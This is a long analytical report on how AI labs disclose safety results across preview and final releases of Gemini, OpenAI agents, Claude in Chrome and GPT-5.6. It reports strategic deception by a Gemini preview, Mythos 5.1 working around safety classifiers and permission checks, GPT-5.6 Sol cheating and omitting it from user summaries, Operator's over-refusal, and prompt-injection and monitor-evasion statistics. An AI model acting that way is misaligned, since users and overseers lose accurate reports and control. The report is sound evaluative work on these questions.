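Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) compares 3 Pro with 2.5 Pro. Text violations fell by 10.4 points, but image violations rose by 3.1 and multilingual ones by 0.2. The score for unjustified refusals changed by 3.7 points, which Google appears to count as worse performance. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". Counting those answers, image violations rose by about 31 per 1,000 prompts like Google's. A firm that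 moved from the finished 2.5 Pro to the 3 Pro preview could therefore have got a model that was safer on text but less safe on images.

The risk report makes it possible to see which version Google used for each test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes the final model from "a similar earlier version":

| Test area | Version behind the reported results |
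| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Final |
| AI research tasks | Final |
| Manipulating people | Final |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Full set on the earlier version, limited checks on the final one |
| Evading oversight and awareness of its situation | Earlier |
| All testing by outside groups | Earlier |

Google decided that the earlier results still applied because its general benchmarks showed no "material capability change". OpenAI had made a similar judgment about o1, but Google explained the difference in the original report and ran at least some weapons tests on the final version. Google did not publish its benchmark comparison of the two versions, so readers have to trust its judgment of what counts as material.

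This matters most for what outside testers reported about the earlier version, which was that it had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions, but they accepted that users might encounter such behavior in rare situations when the model worked as an agent. A developer building an agent on the preview had no published result showing whether the released version behaved the same way.

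Google also improved its methods for eliciting this model's capabilities. The final version solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models, but Google warned that the results were not strictly comparable because only 3 Pro had tools for searching the web and reading long files. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better tools. The model completed none of 13 new simulated multi-stage attacks from start to finish.

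Neither document gives a score for resisting prompt injection, although Google describes several defenses against it. From its first day, the preview could call a shop's functions and read search results, so a missing feature does not explain why there is no score.

Gemini 3 Pro never reached general availability. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists only one version, gemini-3-pro-preview, which was in "public preview" and has a discontinuation date of March 26, 2026. Google shut it down in the Gemini API, its more direct route for developers, on March 9, less than four months after the release.

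### What Gemini 3.1 Pro inherited

The replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data, known limitations, safety policies, and risks and safeguards. It refers them to the 3 Pro risk report for details of the tests for severe risks. Google DeepMind still had that report on its frontier safety page in July 2026, four months after withdrawing 3 Pro.

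Google did run new tests, however. Its automated safety scores barely moved:

| Measure | Change from 3 Pro, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Rule violations, text | +0.10 |
| Rule violations, several languages | +0.11 |
| Rule violations, image input | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02 |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08 |

Google wrote that 3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor "across both safety and tone", but violations rose very slightly on two of the three safety tests, so "about the same" would be a fairer description. Specialist teams also repeated the manual red teaming and got similar results, and the model met Google's launch requirements for child safety.

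Dangerous capabilities changed more than refusal scores did. The average score on RE-Bench rose from 1.04 to 1.27, and on one task 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. These measure whether a model can understand and alter the conditions it is running under, for example by editing its own settings. Google found that 3.1 Pro remained below every critical capability level, but a developer who looked only at the refusal scores would have seen almost no change.

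Google ran most of the severe-risk tests in Deep Think, a mode designed for harder problems. Testing the most powerful setting is a good way to look for an upper limit on what a model can do. But on the cyber tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for how much computing it used, and it showed no greater ability even with a lot of computing. Google had also run the cyber tests in the ordinary mode, so it did test the stronger setting. For the other areas, the card gives new results only in Deep Think.

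The 3 Pro card names jailbreaks and worsening behavior in long conversations as the model's main risks. The 3.1 Pro card refers back to that card, so its readers have to assume that both risks still apply to about the same degree. Referring to older cards avoids repetition, and the shared parts may well be accurate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, still refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and further limitations.

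Google can also release a single feature as a preview on an existing model. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog, dates preview support for computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash to June 24. Google's index lists May 19 as the latest date for that model's card, so Google did not update the card when it added the feature.

### Gemini 4

Google released its next flagship model to different groups of users in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30, 2026, saying it was "rolling out soon". According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, trusted cyber defenders got it first, and Google planned to add paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers next. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

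The model card has the same date, so most users got the card with the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, includes sections on elicitation, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. This is a clear improvement on 2.5 Pro, whose first users had no card.

Google DeepMind has since announced Gemini 4 Carbon. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, Carbon scored 54.8 percent and Argon 42.0. The safety claims on Google's Gemini page are all about Argon, and the index had no card for Carbon in November 2026. The card may be missing because Carbon has not yet been broadly released, since the page offers subscribers only Argon.

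### What developers accept with a preview

Google lets customers use previews in finished products, so the label is mainly a warning that the model may not last. Previews have tighter request limits and come with two weeks' notice of shutdown. They may also change before they become stable, as TechInformed (2026) noted when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. A preview has no fixed end date at first. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread started by Vu_Thanh_Tung, a developer asked how long that preview would last, and the reply recommended stable models for enterprise work.

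Google did not keep to two weeks' notice when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A developer in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had announced the March 9 shutdown on February 26, 11 days earlier. Another complained that 3.1 Pro was much worse at writing, especially humor, and a third said an Android app kept timing out. These are anecdotes, but they show the kind of change that Google's safety scores would not reveal.

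*Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* (Jessie, 2026), a post on the blog of the software vendor EvoLink, reports that Google planned to switch the name "gemini-pro-latest" to 3.1 Pro on March 6. Developers who used that name would have no failed requests to alert them to the change, unlike those who had hard-coded the preview's name.

The advice to use a stable model is sound but was not always easy to follow. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer who used 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash in production asked what should replace them. Google planned to retire both on June 17, 2026, and the newer models the developer could find were still previews. In September, the third-party list *Google models* still showed 3.1 Pro as a preview and described 2.5 Pro as "legacy".

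### What a firm has to test again

A firm that has tested one of these previews should treat the next version as a different model, even if only the end of the name has changed. The shoe shop would need to rerun its tests of harmful requests and honest customers' questions in every language and input type it accepts. Google's average scores are a poor substitute for these tests because a new version can improve on text while getting worse on images.

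The shop should also recheck whether the assistant follows the system prompt, since the score for following instructions safely differed by 6.6 points between the March and May versions of 2.5 Pro. It should test tool calls and prompt injection especially carefully. The cards for 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro contain no scores for prompt injection, so the shop's own results may be the only ones it has. It should also quickly check tone, output format and response times.

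The shop can keep results that don't depend on the model, such as a test showing that its payment software rejects refunds above a set amount. Google is responsible for testing for weapons and cyberattack risks, so the shop doesn't need to repeat those tests, but it should check which version of the model Google tested.

Running the same prompts on both versions, as OpenAI also advises, is possible only while both are available. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro overlapped for 18 days in the Gemini API and 35 days on Google Cloud. That is ample time for a firm that already has a saved set of prompts and automatic scoring, but probably too little for one that has to design its tests after the shutdown notice.

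## Giving a model a browser or a computer

OpenAI and Anthropic both released their first agents for browsers and desktops as previews. An agent is a model that uses tools to do a task in many steps, such as comparing shoes on several websites and then buying a pair. Both companies tested these products separately from the models behind them, and the agents often behaved differently from what a customer would have expected from the chat results.

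OpenAI made five such releases in under six months:

| Product | Launch in 2025 | Model | Published safety results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | January 23 | Built from GPT-4o | Same day |
| Deep research | February 2 | Early version of o3 | February 25 |
| Operator's model in the API | March 11 | Built from GPT-4o | Section added to the Operator card the same day |
| Operator, new model | May 23 | Built from o3 | Addendum the same day |
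| ChatGPT agent | July 17 | Same family as o3 | Same day |

OpenAI's deep research searches the web and writes long reports. Its Operator looks at screenshots of a browser, then clicks and types. OpenAI released both first to subscribers on ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan and limited Operator to the United States (*Introducing deep research*, 2025; *Introducing Operator*, 2025).

Deep research is the only one of the five whose safety results came late. OpenAI tested it before launch but published the results in a system card 23 days afterwards, on the day it opened deep research to the $20 plan (Willison, 2025). The blog post *We're in Deep Research* called the missing card strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted that OpenAI had not even briefly discussed its red teaming. Google's delay with Gemini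 2.5 Pro that spring was about as long, but OpenAI at least published its card in time for the wider release.

The launch also gave customers an early version of o3 ten weeks before OpenAI (2025) published o3's own card.

### Deep research with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports many dangerous-capability results both with and without browsing. The largest gap between the two was on hacking puzzles, but it was mostly illusory.

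| Hacking puzzles solved | No browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, one attempt | Browsing, one attempt, lookups removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school level | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College level | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional level | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The puzzles were public, so the model could find other people's solutions online. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers, the success rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. Browsing had raised the success rate on the college puzzles by 36 points, apparently without making the model noticeably better at hacking.

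Removing these attempts makes sense for measuring whether the model can solve a new problem, but it may understate how useful the model would be to a real attacker, who can also look up known weaknesses. To account for this, OpenAI also checked the scores with lookups included, and they still fell short of its high-risk threshold. It rated deep research medium risk for cyberattacks, the first time it had given a model that rating.

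Browsing made little difference in most other tests. It added 4 points on unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge and 3 on a published biology test. On a set of real software bugs, the model scored 68 percent with or without browsing. OpenAI kept browsing off when it tested the model on changes to OpenAI's own code, because it worried the code could leak onto the internet. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the test left out a tool that the released product had.

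OpenAI did not publish a comparison of refusals with and without browsing. Readers therefore can't tell whether deep research refused less when it could browse, as Yu and colleagues found with other models once they could retrieve documents.

On the BBQ questions where the right answer is "Unknown", deep research scored 63 percent, the same as o1-preview, although OpenAI had largely fixed this weakness in the finished o1. OpenAI wrote that when deep research picked a person, it avoided the stereotype 66 percent of the time, but the table in the card gives 34 percent. If the table is right, the model gave a stereotyped answer to about 24 percent of these questions (0.37 × 0.66).

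OpenAI also wrote a new prompt-injection test with five kinds of attack. Adding up the results gives the following totals:

| Attack | Before safety training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 30 of 986 succeeded (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| Text and images | 18 of 161 succeeded (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

Before the training, attacks that included images worked almost four times as often as those that didn't. The training nearly stopped both kinds from working. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test. It also prevented deep research from visiting web addresses that the model had made up, since an attacker could use one to carry private data out. This protection works even if an injection has already fooled the model.

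### Operator and its bad eyesight

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reused GPT-4o's safety ratings for persuasion and cyberattacks. OpenAI adapted the two tests that it thought computer use could plausibly affect, one on the use of biology tools and one on whether a model could acquire money and computing power on its own.

Operator succeeded on only 1 percent of the biology tasks, but many of its failures came from misreading the screen. In one task, it found the right genome file in all 10 attempts and then gave the wrong letters every time. It had the same trouble with passwords and account numbers, which it usually tried to read from the screen instead of copying and pasting. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10 percent of attempts, or 30 percent with more detailed instructions, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4o in OpenAI's earlier tests.

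OpenAI's "low" ratings were therefore probably right for Operator, but only because having to work through a screen limited what it could do. They would have been a poor guide to a similar model with a text terminal, a tool OpenAI included in ChatGPT agent six months later.

Operator also refused far more harmless requests than GPT-4o. On OpenAI's standard chat test, it complied with 55 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's over-refusal score was a poor guide to Operator's. OpenAI had chosen to make Operator this cautious for its first release.

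An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave an unprotected version of Operator 100 everyday tasks and found 13 harmful mistakes. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before it sent an email or completed a purchase, and estimated that this reduced the risk by about 90 percent. In a test of 607 tasks, the final model asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have.

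The prompt-injection test had only 31 scenarios, all of which had fooled an earlier version. The attacks worked 62 percent of the time with no protection, 47 percent when OpenAI only added warnings to the prompt, and 23 percent after further work on the model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one concerning.

A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected an attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from red teaming and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or 0.34 percent. A task may involve many screens, and if the errors were independent, a 50-screen task would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99664⁵⁰).

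In March, selected developers got the model through the API as "computer-use-preview". They could write their own system messages and let the model operate a whole computer, not just OpenAI's browser. OpenAI warned that system messages made jailbreaks easier and that a prompt injection could do more harm on a user's own machine. Its red teamers tested these risks before the release. OpenAI concluded that the existing safeguards helped but that mistakes and misuse remained possible. It gave no success rates for the attacks, so developers could not tell how likely they were to work.

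The model changed again in May, when OpenAI (2025) announced in an addendum to the o3 card that Operator would switch from GPT-4o to o3. The API version would stay on GPT-4o, so a developer who tried Operator in ChatGPT and then built on the API would have used two different models. OpenAI repeated the injection test, and the rate fell from 23 to 20 percent, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios.

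The addendum seems to contain an error that makes the change on another test, StrongReject, look much bigger. OpenAI listed scores of 0.97 for the new Operator and 0.37 for the old one, but in January 0.37 was GPT-4o's score and Operator scored 0.66. The January test also counted only the most effective tenth of jailbreaks, so the new score isn't comparable with either January score.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology

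ChatGPT agent combined deep research's searching with Operator's browser, and added a terminal and access to services such as Google Drive. It was the first of these agents that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's policy, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence of this. It describes the rating as a precaution after a series of small improvements, since OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp". OpenAI had used the same phrase about its models in the deep research card in February, so the underlying models had come close to the threshold before OpenAI combined all these tools.

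The best evidence on the tools comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested a version of the agent without refusals. It found that the agent was about as good as o3 on tasks where searching didn't help much and better on tasks where it did. On ten very hard questions that required finding particular publications, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent correctly answered none of 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed.

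The product also appeared to change while SecureBio was testing it. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and code, and began answering after about 15 seconds. It then did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions. Because the questions were different, this wasn't a controlled experiment, but the result fits the explanation that the agent's advantage came from its tools. The apparent change also suggests that outside testers may not get the same product from one day to the next.

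OpenAI's own tests showed a smaller difference. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored highest of the models tested on laboratory protocols, but still below the median human expert. Seven outside experts rated its knowledge highly but gave lower ratings to its performance on tasks that required tools, perhaps because of technical glitches. OpenAI found it about as capable as o3 at cyberattacks and AI research.

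Together, these findings suggest that the model supplied most of the capability and that the tools added a modest amount on tasks that depend on searching. The "High" rating was precautionary and does not show that a browser and a terminal had made o3 far more dangerous.

The rating still required stronger safeguards. OpenAI added a fast classifier that screened all of the agent's traffic for conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model that checked those conversations for dangerous content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84 percent of the dangerous ones, and about 35 percent of its alarms were false. The UK AI Security Institute found seven general ways around early versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI then fixed these weaknesses.

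OpenAI also quizzed people without a biology background on making two dangerous agents, with and without the protected product. On one quiz, they averaged 50.5 percent with the product and 44.7 percent without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9 percent with it and 37.8 percent without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a small benefit to novices remains possible.

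### A wider release with weaker resistance to some attacks

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator, so customers might have expected it to be at least as hard to attack. OpenAI's tests of the model alone, without monitors or other protections, gave mixed results:

| Correct behavior (higher is better) | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
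| Protects private data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Refuses to fetch private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on three of the four tests, but it did better than o3 in every category of OpenAI's harder set of harmful chat conversations. On threatening harassment, for example, it scored 0.803 and o3 scored 0.672. Someone who saw only the chat results would not have known that the agent was more likely than its predecessor to hand over private data.

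OpenAI compensated by limiting what a successful attack could do. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted the terminal's internet access. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user looked away. OpenAI said it might later relax these limits. Each relaxation would be a new feature, because an agent with memory, for example, could leak more private data than the one OpenAI tested in July.

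### Anthropic's browser extension, from 1,000 users to everyone who pays

Anthropic launched its computer-use feature as a public beta in October 2024, according to Red Hot Cyber's report on Anthropic's later Chrome extension. The extension began as a research preview in August 2025 for 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's expensive Max plan. Anthropic asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

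Before the preview, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without Anthropic's safety measures and 11.2 percent with them. On a smaller set of four attack types specific to browsers, the measures reduced the rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in an "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for permission less often than by default.

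Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such a product without complete protection. Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for general release and gave this as a reason to keep the preview small. It also blocked Claude from some categories of sites, such as financial services.

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan and changed the label to "beta". By then it had built a harder test, in which an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment and could combine techniques. Anthropic published results for four models. Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate was 13.8 percent with no safeguards, 10.7 percent with the safeguards from the original preview, and 2.0 percent with improved ones. For the newer Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0, 7.6 and 1.4 percent.

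This comparison separates the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. The original safeguards barely helped against the new attacker, but the older Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 with the original ones. A customer who looked only at which model the extension used would have missed the improvement in safeguards, which was the more important change.

In December, Anthropic extended the beta to all its paid plans. On the same day, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), it let users start browser tasks from its desktop app and teach Claude a task by recording the steps.

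The extension became generally available in 2026, still only for paying customers. By then, Anthropic had retired its original test as too easy, because no attack succeeded against its newest models even without additional safeguards. It ran those last tests in Claude Cowork, another of its agent products, rather than in the extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a replacement test with stronger attacks from professional red teamers.

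| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, model alone | With the best safeguards of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 replacement | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 replacement | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 replacement | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

The two results for Opus 4.5 are the most informative in the table. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a failure rate of 1.4 percent for this model with the improved safeguards. Against the stronger attacks, the same model with the best safeguards from that month failed 16.7 percent of the time, about 12 times as often. Changes in the settings and in Anthropic's grading may explain some of the difference, but better attacks probably explain most of it. If so, beta users had less protection against a skilled attacker than the November figure suggested. The zero for Opus 5 could likewise turn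 out to be too optimistic within a year.

### What changed before general availability

Anthropic said it had trained Claude on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. It also improved the software that screens web pages for hidden instructions, and added a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for. It did not report how many attacks it had found through the pilot. The pilot probably helped, but the published results don't show whether its 1,000 volunteers taught Anthropic much that its red teamers hadn't.

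The finished product also needs less supervision. Claude can now act without asking for approval each time, because the new classifier approves or blocks its actions. Anthropic tested this classifier against attacks before switching it on, and it is part of the setup that produced the zero for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave no figures for how often the classifier blocks a harmless action or misses an ordinary mistake, like the misdated medication reminder in OpenAI's tests.

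Anthropic's system cards show that the success rate of attacks depends heavily on what Claude is operating. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

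If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was much lower, so Claude probably resisted some attacks reliably and was easy to fool with others. The average for single attempts doesn't show this difference, and a low average doesn't protect a user who encounters one of the attacks that usually work.

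Later cards report much better results. The Decoder reported in 2026 that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios Anthropic used for Opus 5. On Gray Swan's broader test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

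The September card also describes cases, found through Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, and none occurred in the Chrome extension. Still, a product that replaces human approval with automatic checks depends on the model respecting those checks, and an injection test doesn't measure whether it does.

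### Agents without a safety report of their own

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusually open about their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 agent products and found agent-specific system cards for only four. For 25 of the products, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests. Most of the products ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the closest thing to a safety report many customers could find was the underlying model's system card.

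Such a card can still be useful. A model's knowledge of biology doesn't change much when another company puts it in a browser, and OpenAI had good reason to start from o3's results when it assessed the new Operator. But a model's card usually can't cover the websites an agent visits, the accounts it can open or the point at which it asks for permission, because the company that builds the agent chooses these.

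A developer may test its model without the tools the model ships with. OpenAI released o3 with web browsing, but the factual-error scores in o3's system card came from tests without browsing. OpenAI pointed this out three months later, when it compared o3 with ChatGPT agent and reported better o3 scores with browsing. In this case, the card made the product look more prone to factual errors than it was.

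With prompt injection, the error is more likely to understate the risk. Suppose the shoe shop builds its own agent on Opus 5 to check suppliers' websites and reorder stock. Anthropic reported zero for its Chrome extension with page screening and a classifier that checks every action. If the shop has no equivalent protections, the 3.8 percent for the model alone is a better starting point. But that figure also comes from Anthropic's browser setup, and the shop's agent might be easier to fool or have access to a company bank account.

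## Previews for chosen partners: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a new flagship model to chosen partners before releasing anything similar to the public. These previews had most of their features from the start but very few users, whom the companies had picked partly because they trusted them. Both companies then had to decide whether tests that were good enough for a few vetted organizations were also good enough for everyone else.

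### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, with a full system card but no general release. In June, the public got a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As with o1-preview and o1, the preview's results come from an earlier model than the one most firms would build on.

The two configurations share the same weights but differ in some of their safeguards. Results from testing the model without safeguards therefore apply to both, while results from testing it with Fable's safeguards apply only to Fable.

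Suppose one of Fable's safeguards diverts 95 of every 100 dangerous questions to a weaker model, so the strong model handles only five. If Anthropic lifts that safeguard for a partner, all 100 questions reach the strong model, and only its training to refuse can stop it from answering them. The partner would be wrong to rely on Fable's score, even though the weights are the same.

Holding Mythos Preview back kept its abilities from the public for only a limited time, at least by one measure. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the company's new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on this test, with about a third as much output. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, three months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

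Fable 5's release was interrupted. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw both configurations, which Anthropic restored on July 1. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the growing power of the latest models had made the Trump administration rethink its hands-off approach. Firms that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days, even if their own tests had gone well.

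### What the GPT-5.6 preview covered

OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline. GPT-5.6 has three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement routine because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders.

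Partners could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not in ChatGPT. The models took in text and images and produced text, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sol also had a "max" setting for longer reasoning and an "ultra" mode that splits a task among several agents. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that ultra mode runs four agents at once by default. In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked whether the government's involvement meant this was a "tamed down version".

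OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards let honest customers do their work. It warned partners that the safeguards might block legitimate requests, or delay an answer while a second model reviewed it. Trusted testers are a sensible choice for this because they have real work to do and will notice when something stops them. Like the Be My Eyes testers, they are less useful for learning what an attacker would try.

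### Two cards, 13 days apart

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on the first day of the preview. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on July 9, when all three models became generally available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Much of the text is identical in the two cards, so the differences are easy to find.

| Item (scores are for Sol unless noted) | June 26 | July 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
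| Resists prompt injection through connected apps | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Resists prompt injection through search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Forecast harassment violations per 100,000 turns | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Most dangerous biology requests, not_unsafe | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Harmless biology requests, not_overrefuse | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| OpenAI's internal hacking challenges | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Biology monitor, dangerous examples caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
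| Cyber monitor, dangerous examples caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cyber monitor, user prompts only | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cyber monitor, model's answers only | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | None | Hacking, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards |
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general availability |

OpenAI almost certainly reused most of the June results in the later card. It notes in both cards that its evaluations vary somewhat between runs, so new runs would be unlikely to match the old scores to the last decimal on so many tests. The health scores, the forecasts of bad behavior and the outside tests by SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and METR are also the same in both cards.

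Reusing results after 13 days is reasonable if the model has not changed. The matching scores can't confirm that, because they would also match if OpenAI had adjusted the weights without repeating the tests. Unlike the o3-mini card, neither card identifies the checkpoint used for every test. SecureBio, for example, worked with two pre-release checkpoints and a version without refusals.

The figures that changed are for the cyber monitor, which reads conversations and blocks dangerous help with hacking. OpenAI had kept revising its safeguards during this period, so the monitor was the right thing to test again. It got better at catching dangerous prompts and slightly worse at catching dangerous answers. Overall, it would miss about 194 of 1,000 examples like OpenAI's, up from 184. OpenAI had chosen difficult examples, so the monitor may miss a much smaller share in ordinary use.

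The July card also adds a claim near the top that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Better detection by the reasoning model that makes the final decision can't explain much of this, since OpenAI describes its performance as comparable to that of the reasoning model used for GPT-5.5. Stricter rules and additional classifiers probably account for some of the increase. Blocked harmless requests may also account for some, but the monitor results in both cards leave out false alarms.

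OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards could interfere with legitimate work, and let people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Fable 5 makes a similar switch automatically. A company building on the API would presumably have to program its own fallback.

OpenAI narrowed one claim between the June and July cards. In June, it described its models as better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In the corresponding section of the July card, it described them as better at this than at reliably carrying out autonomous attacks, from start to finish, on "hardened targets". Many real targets are poorly defended, so the July claim covers fewer attacks. The summary at the front of the July card still has the broader wording.

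Two dated notes record other changes. On June 27, a day after publishing the preview card, OpenAI redrew some plots about "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it. The July card still includes this note, so it is an edited version of the preview card. On August 3, OpenAI added a new kind of prompt-injection test.

### What UK AISI added

UK AISI received early access to Sol. The institute's results make up most of the new evidence in the July card, and they make the model look somewhat more dangerous than the preview card did.

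In June, the main outside evidence on hacking came from the security company Irregular, which found Sol about as capable as GPT-5.5 or slightly more so. UK AISI found a larger gap. Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Sol did not complete a second simulation with stronger defenses.

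UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to and it already had access. The simulated networks UK AISI used were smaller and simpler than real ones. Its conclusion fits OpenAI's decision to rate Sol "High" for cyberattacks, below the top level, "Critical". It also helps explain why "hardened targets" is the safer wording.

OpenAI also tested whether a second model could detect bad behavior by reading Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and found this about as easy as with GPT-5.5. UK AISI found Sol easier to monitor for someone who can read that reasoning, but harder for someone who sees only its actions and messages. In tests that encouraged cheating, Sol often wrote in its reasoning that its method was cheating, then played this down or left it out of its summary for the user. A firm that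 checks an agent by reading its final report would therefore get less protection than OpenAI's average suggests.

The sabotage tests were more reassuring. UK AISI found no confirmed case in which Sol sabotaged AI safety research on its own initiative. When the institute placed Sol partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 1 percent of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76 percent of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not tell the user. Sol sometimes noticed that it was being tested, which makes the low rates less informative.

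The outside testers seem to disagree about cheating. OpenAI reports that METR found an unusually high rate of it, so high that METR did not consider its usual estimate of the model's abilities reliable. UK AISI recorded attempted cheating in 12 percent of Sol's runs on hacking tasks, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. The two groups used different tasks and may have counted cheating differently.

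### Zero percent, or a few hours?

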